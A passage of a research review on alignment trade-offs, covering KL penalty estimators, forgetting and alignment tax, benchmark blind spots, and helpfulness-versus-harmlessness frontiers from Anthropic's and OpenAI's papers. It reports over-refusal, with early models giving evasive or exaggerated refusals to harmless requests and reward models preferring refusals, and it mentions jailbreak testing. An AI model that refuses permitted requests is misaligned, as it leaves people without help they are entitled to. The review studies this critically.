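Many RLHF libraries use an alternative estimator that John Schulman proposed in 2020. It adds the ratio π_ref/π, minus one, to each log-ratio, which keeps the estimate from going negative. The added term averages zero in theory but can be very large. It is 999 when a response is 1,000 times as probable under the reference as under the policy. Here such responses were mostly negative reviews, which the trained model rarely wrote. The estimator averaged 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54 when using one response per prompt, and the standard deviation was still 0.79 with ten. The low average, which Amini and colleagues attribute to numerical problems, would move the model almost half a nat to the left on a frontier plot.

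Their estimator compares the models' full next-token distributions at each position of a sampled response, not just the probabilities of the drawn token. The estimate is still correct on average, can't be negative, and needs no extra runs of either model. With one response per prompt, its standard deviation was 0.11. The simple estimator would need about twice as many responses to match that.

The choice of estimator also affects training, which requires estimating the gradient of the KL penalty. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each of two gradient estimators, with β between 0.01 and 0.1. Models trained with the lower-variance estimator made up 76% of the points on the combined reward-KL frontier and 95% of those at a KL below 5 nats. Both shares were statistically significant, but they don't measure how much reward the lower-variance estimator adds, and the test covered one small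 model on one task. Still, two papers could run the same algorithm at the same β and get different frontiers because their software estimates the penalty differently.

### The case for the starting model

Researchers usually defend measuring from the starting model by saying that it has abilities worth keeping. A reward model covers only part of what makes a model useful, and KL from the starting model is supposed to stand in for the rest. Ramé and colleagues take this view, describing KL from the fine-tuned model as "reflecting the forgetting of pre-trained knowledge". Lambert gives a more modest reason, that the starting model has a style developers want to stay close to.

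The defence is strongest when every method starts from the same capable model and training is meant to change only one trait. A developer who wants a good assistant to be more polite has little reason to accept large changes in its other behaviour. If two policies are equally polite, the one closer to the starting model is the safer choice, at least until someone tests their abilities directly.

The case for measuring distance from the starting model is weaker when that model is unfinished. On MixEval, a collection of knowledge and reasoning tests, the fine-tuned Llama 3 base model in *Learn Your Reference Model* averaged 64.8. After alignment, all nine versions averaged between 70.8 and 71.6. Moving away from the starting model went along with better results, so distance from it was hardly a drawback. Alignment had more room to harm Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an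 assistant. Its average rose only slightly, from 74.7 to between 75.2 and 76.1, while its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, fell from 44.9 to between 38.4 and 41.6 in all nine versions.

The fine-tuned model is also an odd reference for measuring the loss of pretrained knowledge, because fine-tuning may already have damaged some of that knowledge. A policy at zero KL from the fine-tuned model would keep all of that damage. Lambert describes how OpenAI's InstructGPT project addressed lower scores on standard language tests by adding a training term that rewards the policy for predicting pretraining text. That term protects the pretrained model's abilities more directly than staying close to the fine-tuned model does.

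Training is supposed to remove some of the starting model's behaviour. If that model readily gives dangerous instructions, a policy that has stopped doing so must have a higher KL than one that hasn't changed. Penalising that change makes sense only if the improvement counts for enough on the benefit axis. For an update to a deployed assistant, the version already in use may be a better reference than the original fine-tuned model, since users would notice changes from the version they know.

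## Measuring lost capability instead of KL

Researchers often use KL from the starting model as a proxy for lost capability, but they can also measure the loss directly by testing the model on ordinary tasks and plotting reward against its scores. The capability a model loses through alignment training is called the alignment tax.

### Reward against forgetting

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) made such plots for OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. After teaching it to follow instructions, they trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, mostly with rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the model generates 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts and trains on the ones a reward model scores highest for each prompt. The reward axis shows scores from that same reward model, so it is a proxy reward.

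The other axis is the score on one of three groups of tasks: commonsense questions, reading comprehension, and French-to-English translation. As the reward rose during training, the reading and translation scores kept falling. The commonsense score rose at first and then fell, so on that plot some early checkpoints dominate the starting model.

Lin and colleagues tried several ways of reducing the tax, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the parameters, and keeping the output probabilities close to the starting model's. The simplest was model averaging, which blends the parameters from before RLHF, θ₀, with those from after it, θ:

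θ_avg = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ

If a parameter is 0.10 before RLHF and 0.30 after, averaging with α = 0.5 gives 0.20. As with interpolation in the WARP experiments, varying α from 0 to 1 traces a curve from one training run. Averaging had a better frontier than nearly all the other methods.

In a separate experiment with PPO, Lin and colleagues compared averaging to KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The larger penalties reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave a much better trade-off between reward and forgetting. However, they tested only three penalty strengths, while α can be varied continuously. Weaker penalties would probably not have helped, since in more than 20 runs PPO collapsed when the penalty was below 0.05, and the model often refused to answer or stopped mid-sentence. Stronger penalties, which they did not test, might have done better at keeping forgetting very low.

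According to the paper, averaging works because the two models rely on partly different features of the text, so the averaged model can use others when one is misleading. This should help most in the lower layers, which handle general information that every task needs, such as word meaning. As predicted, averaging only the first 8 of the 26 layers improved both the reward and the task scores.

Lin and colleagues then gave the lower, middle and upper layers separate values of α. They applied this version to Zephyr-7B-β, an open model trained with DPO, and used GPT-4 as the judge. The win rate rose from 8.10% to 9.32%, and scores on all three task groups rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points. The blended model therefore dominates the original on four axes, but the evidence is weak because the benchmark has 805 prompts, which gives a win rate near 8% a standard error of about one point.

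### KL as a predictor of forgetting

The strongest evidence for KL as a stand-in for lost capability comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, each on a single new task (mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use). Some were trained by supervised fine-tuning on example answers and others by GRPO without a KL penalty. They plotted accuracy on the new task against performance on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test. At the same new-task accuracy, the GRPO models had lost much less performance on the unrelated benchmarks.

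To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that they could train hundreds of times. They first trained it to label images of digits and of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so the network could solve the task in many ways. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

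The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π_ref ‖ π) measured on the new task, which is the opposite order from the usual RLHF penalty. A single quadratic curve in this KL fitted both training methods and explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The usual order explained 93%, measures of how far the parameters had moved 34% to 58%, and changes in internal activations 52% to 55%.

An intervention suggests that this is more than a correlation. For the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that give perfect accuracy at the lowest possible KL. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training therefore doesn't have to cause more forgetting, and how much it causes seems to depend on how far the labels pull the model from its starting point.

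In the language models, KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. That is a strong relationship, but the typical prediction error is still about 54% of the standard deviation in forgetting (√0.29 ≈ 0.54). KL is therefore useful for telling apart models that forgot a lot from models that forgot little, but unreliable for small differences. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why a large KL on the new task disrupts old abilities, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

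### Replications and challenges

Later work also finds that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but it gives less support to KL as the explanation. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found less forgetting under reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They found that removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following, and they attribute the advantage to training on the model's own current responses. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when they regenerated its training responses from the model at the start of each pass through the data. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports no large drop in performance on a series of image tasks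 after removing the penalty.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports KL more directly. In its experiments, models trained for safety were fine-tuned further on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with many different settings. Their safety and helpfulness rewards both fell as their KL per token from the safety-trained model grew.

The main challenge to KL as a measure of lost capability comes from *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026). They used six baseline methods to teach models new facts from documents, then compared KL on those documents with forgetting on two benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MATH consists of competition problems. With two models, two sets of documents and two benchmarks, there were eight correlations,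 ranging from −0.55 to +0.54. All four were positive for invented news stories, but three of the four were negative for biomedical articles.

Each correlation covers only six methods, so a value below about 0.81 is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and none of the eight correlations is firm evidence by itself. But an R² of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84 between predicted and actual forgetting, and six methods would very rarely produce −0.55 if the true value were that high. The biomedical articles generally caused less forgetting, so there was less to predict. At the least, the relationship from *RL's Razor* doesn't carry over reliably to this kind of training.

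A proof in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) suggests why. It shows that KL limits how much performance on an old task can drop, if the KL is measured on that task's own text. KL measured on the new task's text gives the same guarantee only if the two kinds of text are similar enough. A policy can stay close to its starting model on chat prompts and still change a great deal on French sentences. The guarantee is also only an upper limit on the loss, so a large KL on the old task may come with no loss at all.

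KL also compares only models' outputs. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines the internals of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that Shenfeld and colleagues used, after it was trained on science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's circuits (groups of internal components that carry out particular tasks) than supervised fine-tuning did, but it learned the new task more slowly. The paper suggests that preserving circuits may help explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, since KL between outputs does not fully predict forgetting.

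### Do the two results conflict?

The success of model averaging is consistent with *RL's Razor*. Lin and colleagues tested a KL penalty during training, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured the KL of finished models. Averaging pulls a model back toward its starting point, so it may reach a given reward at a lower KL than penalized PPO. The results would conflict if averaged and penalized models with equal KL on the new task had forgotten different amounts. The reward-forgetting plots don't include KL, but anyone with the saved models could measure it.

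Findings conflict more on training on a model's own responses. This seemed to protect models in *RL's Razor*, but Lin and colleagues found a substantial alignment tax with rejection sampling fine-tuning, which also trains on the model's own responses. The type of reward may explain the difference. The reward in *RL's Razor* marks each answer as right or wrong. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, basic policy-gradient training with this kind of reward converges to the policy closest to the starting model among those that are always right. Once every answer is right, training stops changing the policy. With a reward model, some other response can nearly always score a little higher, so there is no such stopping point. The evidence from *RL's Razor* is therefore weaker for preference training, which produced most of the reward-KL plots in the alignment literature.

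### Benchmarks that miss the loss

Measuring capability directly works only if the benchmark covers what training damaged. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on seven benchmarks before and after fine-tuning it on the invented news stories. The first column of scores is for the base model, before its developers trained it to act as an assistant.

| Benchmark | Base model | Assistant | After fine-tuning | Loss |
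|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 49.5 | 53.7 | 52.3 | 1.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 | 1.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 42.1 | 42.9 | 38.3 | 4.6 |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 38.1 | 39.8 | 40.7 | −0.9 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 | 14.9 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 | 25.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 | 9.2 |

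For the same model, a paper that used only the first four benchmarks would report an average loss of 1.7 points, and one that used only the last three would report 16.5. The large losses are in the skills that assistant training had improved most, with a correlation of 0.83 between the earlier gain and the later loss. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning pushes a model back toward its base version. A capability axis of tests the base model already did well on will therefore tend to miss this kind of damage.

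Another problem with GPQA is that its questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and a model that starts at 30% can fall only about 5 points before it reaches chance. Losses are also hard to see on a saturated benchmark, where scores are near the maximum. Suppose a test has 95 easy questions and 5 hard ones, and a model gets all the easy ones right. If training halves the number of hard questions it gets right, from 4 to 2, its score falls only from 99% to 97%.

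In a recent example from safety training, *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for making models resist requests for harmful content. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for disturbances to a model's internal activations that would make it misbehave, and trains the model to behave well despite them. CAT is a related method. LPA, the method the paper introduces, applies the same idea to 66 statements about personality, such as "I choose words with care", and uses no harmful requests. The table shows results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. MT-Bench is a test of conversation, scored out of 10.

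| Model | Harmful requests answered (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 7.9 |
| LAT | 0 | 61.3 | 45.8 | 7.6 |
| CAT | 1 | 60.5 | 67.7 | 6.9 |
| LPA | 5 | 61.4 | 73.7 | 7.3 |
| LPA-overfit | 1 | 60.7 | 66.0 | 4.7 |

LAT lowers accuracy by 1.7 points on MMLU but by 29.6 on GSM8K. Multistep problems can magnify a small loss of reliability. If a problem takes five steps and any mistake makes the answer wrong, a fall in accuracy per step from 94.5% to 85.5% lowers the final score from 75% to 46%.

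A model can score lower without losing the ability being tested, because it may refuse the question or answer in a format that the grader can't read. When Le and colleagues applied LAT to an older Llama 2 model, its GSM8K score fell from 24.4% to 7.7%, and its score on harmless requests fell from 78% to 13%. Much of the apparent loss of reasoning may therefore be a general failure to respond normally. The Llama 3 model still scored 92% on harmless requests, so this explanation is weaker for its 29.6-point loss.

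Shenfeld and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing how models internally represent random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. Formatting therefore probably doesn't fully explain the supervised models' lower benchmark scores.

### From a frontier to a single point

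The main version of LPA had to lose less than 2% on MMLU. LPA-overfit could lose up to 15% in exchange for stronger resistance to attacks. A rule like this picks one model from a frontier. Suppose four settings have these results:

| Setting | MMLU loss (points) | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 12 |
| B | 1.9 | 5 |
| C | 2.1 | 1 |
| D | 6.0 | 0.5 |

All four are on the frontier. A limit of 2 points selects B, and a limit of 2.5 selects C, which cuts successful attacks by four-fifths while losing another 0.2 points of MMLU. With about 14,000 questions, a single MMLU score near 63% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so which of the two meets the limit could easily be due to chance. A reader who sees only B can't tell that C was available.

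A limit is still a sensible way to choose a model for deployment, since a developer may have a firm minimum standard. It works best for comparing methods when every method gets the same limit and a full sweep of settings, and when the benchmark is sensitive to the damage. MMLU doesn't seem sensitive enough here, since LAT on Llama 3 also meets the 2-point limit despite losing almost two-fifths of its GSM8K score. On Llama 2, LPA-overfit loses only 0.1 points on MMLU and resists attacks better than the main version, so the MMLU limit alone would have favoured it, even though its score on harmless requests falls from 78% to 60%.

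Le and colleagues report that LPA loses at most 0.9% of performance, but in their own results on Llama 3 it loses 1.6 points on MMLU and 0.6 points on MT-Bench's 10-point scale. LPA is still a good compromise on that model, as it lowers the GSM8K score far less than LAT does. But it doesn't dominate LAT, which answers fewer harmful requests and scores higher on MT-Bench.

### Axes missing from the plot

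Even a well-chosen capability benchmark adds only a second axis to a plot. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) scored models on five: factuality, conciseness, safety, proactivity and diversity. They trained a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B model further with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. The factuality and conciseness scores are how often a larger Llama model judged a response to be at least as good as a reference answer. The safety score combines measures of harmful answers, needless refusals and general harmlessness. Proactivity measures how well a refusal also offers safe guidance, and diversity measures how much 16 responses to the same prompt differ. The table gives the results, out of 100, on test prompts similar to the training data.

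| Model | Factuality | Safety | Conciseness | Proactivity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned start | 74.0 | 86.0 | 61.2 | 53.9 | 46.9 |
| PPO | 77.6 | 95.9 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 48.0 |
| DPO | 76.5 | 96.6 | 43.1 | 94.0 | 47.4 |
| KTO | 79.7 | 98.0 | 40.1 | 86.3 | 45.9 |
| ORPO | 77.6 | 93.4 | 61.9 | 72.8 | 48.5 |

KTO dominates every other model in the table on factuality and safety, but is dominated by all of them on conciseness and diversity. On all five axes together, none of the four trained methods dominates another, and only the starting model is dominated. Each method appears at a single setting, so these are points rather than frontiers, but the choice of axes can also change which of two whole frontiers dominates.

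Adding axes makes dominance rarer. If the axes are unrelated and there are no ties, a given method has a 1 in 4 chance of beating another on both axes when there are two, but only a 1 in 32 chance of beating it on every axis when there are five. With many axes, a plot may rule out almost no methods, and users then have to decide which qualities matter for their purpose.

Diversity, a third axis, also depends on how researchers measure it. The diversity score in the table is an average of three measures and hardly varies between methods. But on one of the three, which compares the meanings of sentences, every trained method except ORPO is less diverse than the starting model.

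The rankings also depend on the prompts and the starting model. On less familiar prompts, KTO no longer dominates DPO on factuality and safety. Its factuality score is slightly higher, at 66.9 against 66.2, but its safety score is lower, at 80.3 against 91.7. On the harmful prompts in that test, the LLaMA model gave harmful answers 11.0% of the time when trained with DPO and 28.6% when trained with KTO. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the training with a Qwen2 model, the order reversed, with 42.4% for DPO and 16.9% for KTO, although they describe the trade-offs as consistent across the two models.

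## Helpfulness against harmlessness, from crowdworker ratings to refusal rates

Janiak and colleagues combined harmful answers and needless refusals into a single safety score. Developers of AI assistants more often plot helpfulness and harmlessness on separate axes, because training that reduces harmful answers tends to make a model less useful. Anthropic published influential plots of this kind in 2022, with both axes based on crowdworkers' preferences. Newer plots often show how well a model resists dangerous requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

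### From votes to Elo scores

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the preferences. At each turn of a conversation, a crowdworker compared two responses. In helpfulness conversations, crowdworkers asked for help with a text-based task and chose the more helpful response. In harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response.

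To compare finished models, the researchers had crowdworkers chat with two models at once and choose between their responses. They then converted the win rates to Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Here Δ is one model's Elo lead over the other. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 200 points to winning 76%. This is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo points.

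Only differences between Elo scores are meaningful, so a model with a high harmlessness Elo may still be dangerous if the models it is compared with are worse. The differences also depend on which models are included. Suppose models A and B each win half of their comparisons with each other, but A beats a third model, C, 90% of the time and B beats it 75% of the time. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the best-fitting scores put A about 41 points ahead of B. Without C, A and B would have the same score.

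Careless voting shrinks the differences between Elo scores. If attentive raters would prefer A to B 80% of the time, A leads by 241 points. If half of the votes are coin flips, the win rate falls to 65% and the lead to 108 points. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. Bai and colleagues also got Elo scores for one group of models that were closer together than in earlier work, and they think the main reason is that they had changed how they sampled responses. Elo scores from different studies therefore can't be compared on the same plot.

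### Why the early models refused so much

Anthropic's first experiments found a strong conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness data. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so these models had learned preferences that the other dataset contradicted.

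Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data affected larger reward models less. Raising the weight on the harmlessness data from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% for a 52-billion-parameter one.

The conflict also appeared in the trained policies. Many early ones gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how easy it is to score well on harmlessness. A policy only has to recognize a dangerous request and decline it, whereas being helpful takes many skills. Training had therefore pushed harmlessness too far while helpfulness could still improve.

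The data collection method made this worse. Because crowdworkers chose the more harmful response at every turn, the conversations got steadily worse and contained few examples of a good reply to a hostile user. The researchers wanted the model to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining its objections and perhaps talking the user out of a harmful plan. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and recommended that future crowdworkers choose the best response instead of the worst.

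### Constitutional AI's frontier

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to get the same benefit without human harmlessness labels. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model criticized and rewrote each answer according to a written principle drawn at random from a set of 16. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. This model then produced pairs of responses, and another language model chose the less harmful one in each pair, again following a written principle. Those choices replaced the human harmlessness labels in training a reward model, while the helpfulness labels still came from people. Finally, the researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning.

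The paper plots harmlessness Elo against helpfulness Elo for several 52-billion-parameter models. Each curve follows a training run, and the paper calls the result a rough outline of a Pareto frontier. The constitutional models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than two models trained with human feedback, one on helpfulness data alone and the other on both helpfulness and harmlessness data.

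Anthropic's April 2023 policy memo, also titled *Constitutional AI*, makes a stronger claim than the paper. It calls the result a "Pareto improvement" and describes the constitutional model as both more helpful and more harmless than standard RLHF. Anthropic's public post *Claude's Constitution* also says that the method can produce a Pareto improvement. The paper compares harmlessness at equal helpfulness and says that the models became more harmless without a great loss of helpfulness, which leaves room for some loss. One method's curve can lie outside another's even if its finished model is less helpful than the other's.

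The plot leaves out error bars for clarity. It and a companion chart use 8,135 harmlessness comparisons among 24 model snapshots. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each snapshot would appear in about 680 of them, and its Elo score would have a standard error of roughly 13 points. The order of neighbouring points on one curve is therefore weak evidence, though a gap between curves that persists along their whole length is much stronger evidence.

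### What the raters were told

For these comparisons, Anthropic told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, because a canned "I can't answer that" does no direct harm but hides the model's reasoning and helps nobody. Anthropic also found that its earlier assistant could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation after an objectionable question.

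The instruction also changes what the harmlessness axis measures. Suppose two models respond to 100 dangerous prompts, and both responses are harmless on 80 of them. On the other 20, each model gives the worse response ten times. If raters split the 80 harmless pairs evenly, the models tie. But if one model always explains its refusals and the other never does, raters following the instruction prefer the first model in all 80 pairs. It then wins 90% of the comparisons and leads by 382 Elo points, although the two models do equally badly on the other 20 prompts, where harm occurred.

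Something similar happened to the model trained on both kinds of human feedback. Its harmlessness Elo fell late in training, even though its score on a separate 0-to-4 harmfulness scale fell steadily throughout. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model had become more evasive, which the raters now penalized. They also think the instruction explains why this model's harmlessness score was much closer to the helpfulness-only model's than in Anthropic's previous paper.

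The 0-to-4 scale also has weaknesses. A language model assigned the scores, having been trained to predict how successful crowdworkers considered their own attempts to provoke harm, and the test used 64 hand-picked prompts. Still, the constitutional models also improved on this scale during training, so their progress was not merely a change in style. It is less clear how much of their Elo lead over the human-feedback model came from style.

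The comparison was also uneven because the human-feedback model learned from labels Anthropic had collected earlier, when raters tended to reward evasion, while the new raters judged it by the opposite standard. A third model, trained on human labels collected under the new instruction, would have shown how much of the improvement came from AI feedback and how much from the change in instruction.

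### Harmful compliance against over-refusal

Elo helpfulness scores come mostly from ordinary requests, so a model that handles those well may score highly even if it refuses anything that sounds dangerous. Later evaluations test directly for this fault, called over-refusal. XSTest, for example, contains harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a computer program.

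OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) uses XSTest for one axis and StrongREJECT for the other. StrongREJECT combines dangerous requests with jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get around a model's safety training. The plotted score, goodness@0.1, is the average safety of the responses to the 10% of jailbreaks that work best on each request. This is more demanding than an average over all jailbreaks, because a model can't make up for failing against the strongest ones by resisting many weak ones.

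The training method teaches a model the text of OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model for helpfulness, without safety data. It then gives a model the relevant rules along with each prompt, collects the reasoning and answers, removes the rules from the prompts, and fine-tunes on the resulting examples, so that the model learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, OpenAI applies reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the rules.

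According to OpenAI, its o1 model was a Pareto improvement over GPT-4o and other leading models of the time because it resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless prompts. This is weak evidence for comparing methods, since the models came from different companies and differed in their data, their general ability and how long they reasoned before answering. The error bars come from resampling the test results, so they don't account for these differences. The natural baseline would have been a version of o1 with the same abilities and ordinary refusal training.

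Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, welcomes the results but objects that they only concern whether a model follows OpenAI's content policy, not whether it has goals that people would want. He also objects that attackers had designed the jailbreaks for models that don't reason about safety rules, so new attacks aimed at o1's reasoning might do better. This second objection affects how to read the plot, because a point on the jailbreak axis describes how a model performs against a particular set of attacks. The point can move inward when attackers adapt, even if the model stays the same.

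### Two readings of one threshold

Suppose a model can only answer in full or refuse. It gives each prompt a danger score and refuses prompts that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless requests, so harmlessness rises as helpfulness falls.

In the table, danger scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. For the plain prompts, harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 3. For the tricky prompts, harmless requests sound more dangerous and average 1, while harmful ones are better disguised and average 2.

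| Threshold | Plain: harmless refused (%) | Plain: harmful answered (%) | Tricky: harmless refused (%) | Tricky: harmful answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.9 | 2.3 | 50.0 | 15.9 |
| 1.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 30.9 | 30.9 |
| 2.0 | 2.3 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 50.0 |

Each pair of columns traces a trade-off curve, and the curve for tricky prompts is far worse, although the model is the same. A test with both kinds of prompt would give a curve in between, and its position would depend on the mix, so two developers could publish very different frontiers for the same model.

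Reward models trained only for harmlessness mostly learned to prefer refusals in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained some reward models on only the harmlessness half of Anthropic's 2022 data. These preferred the refusal 98.7% of the time on XSTest prompts that a model should refuse, but preferred the answer only 5.8% of the time on prompts that it should answer.

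Extreme policies can also be hard to remove from a frontier. In *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Mistral model with DPO on safety data alone. Its written answers scored 96.9 for harmlessness, the highest of six methods, but 4.3 for helpfulness on the Alpaca benchmark. The paper's own method scored 95.2 and 13.3. Most people would give up 1.7 points of harmlessness for three times the helpfulness, but the safety-only model stays on the frontier because no other model in the comparison is as harmless. For the same reason, a model that refuses everything would nearly always be on the frontier.

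In this simplified setting, the trade-off exists only because the model sometimes confuses harmful and harmless prompts, so better recognition would improve both scores. Deliberative alignment plausibly works this way. In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for an untraceable payment method in a simple cipher, and o1 decodes it, compares it with the rules and refuses. But *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues) still describes following safety principles without refusing benign requests as a significant challenge.

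### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

Better recognition has a limit, because people with different aims can send the same words. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3, in which two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. The details were equally dangerous in both cases, but o3 had learned to judge the request rather than the answer.

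OpenAI therefore changed what training rewards. In the new method, safe-completion training, a model may answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest alternatives. Each response gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h · s

A severe violation has s = 0, so it gets no reward however useful it is. A response can score as helpful by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's underlying needs in another way, such as explaining a refusal and pointing to safer options.

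In an example with invented scores, a dangerous full answer with h = 1 and s = 0 earns a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a refusal that offers good alternatives, with h = 0.5 and s = 1, earns 0.5. Training therefore favours the refusal with alternatives, whereas a reward based only on correct refusals would score both refusals equally. But the product can still favour a less safe response. A detailed answer with h = 0.9 and a borderline safety score of 0.6 earns 0.54, slightly more than the refusal with alternatives. The formula sets an exchange rate between safety and helpfulness, much as β sets one between KL and reward.

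Yuan and colleagues tested the method in two comparisons. In the controlled one, two models similar to o4-mini differed only in their safety training. The other compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used the new method but also differed in many other ways. The researchers sorted about 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT prompts into benign, dual-use (having both legitimate and harmful applications) and malicious, and collected four responses per prompt from each model. An automated grader judged whether each response was safe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

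In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious prompts. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the controlled models were equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

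The rating scale partly explains the large gain on malicious prompts. It gives 1 to a bare refusal, 2 to safety education, and 3 to concrete alternatives that advance the user's goal. A model that adds a paragraph of advice to each refusal would gain a point or more, whether or not the user wanted the advice.

As a check, three to five people compared each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy or the models' names.

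| Comparison | Model | Rated safe (%) | Judged more helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal training | 87 | 30 |
| Controlled | Safe-completion training | 90 | 53 |
| Production | o3 | 85 | 32 |
| Production | GPT-5 Thinking | 90 | 56 |

The reviewers found the safe-completion models more helpful and at least as safe, so the improvement is not just due to the automated scale. The controlled comparison is the best evidence in this literature that the new training can improve both helpfulness and safety, because the two models differ only in their safety training. But the reviewers were judging other people's prompts, and someone who sent one of those prompts might value the alternatives less.

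Rating helpfulness only on safe responses is sensible, since a detailed answer to a dangerous request shouldn't count in a model's favour. Zhang, Torr and colleagues likewise rank a harmful, detailed answer below a harmful, useless one. But the rule means each model's average covers a different set of prompts. Suppose two models both score 4 on ten easy prompts. On ten hard ones, model A gives safe, partial answers that score 2, and model B gives unsafe ones. A's average is 3, and B's is 4 because its ten unsafe answers are excluded. B looks more helpful, though the two models score the same on the prompts where both are safe. In OpenAI's tests, the new models were generally safe at least as often as the old ones, so this effect probably lowered their helpfulness scores relative to the old models'.

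OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy required refusal when a prompt came too close to seeking instructions for wrongdoing. The new one prohibits responses that would make harm materially easier, but allows others, such as a broad overview of how car thieves operate. A looser definition of "unsafe" lets a model be more helpful without a violation, just as Anthropic's new instruction changed which model counted as harmless. The human reviewers' judgments are again useful here because the reviewers used their own idea of safety rather than either policy.

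### Is the conflict real?

If partial and redirected answers can improve both scores, the older models were not on the best possible frontier, and some of the apparent conflict came from outright refusals. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) supports this for open models. It has a model rewrite a sensitive prompt to express a plausible legitimate need, then revise its original response with that need in mind. It then fine-tunes the model on its own improved responses, without using a larger model as a teacher.

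The table shows results before any fine-tuning on Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 prompts that a responsible model shouldn't comply with. A language model compared each revised response with the original. The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties.

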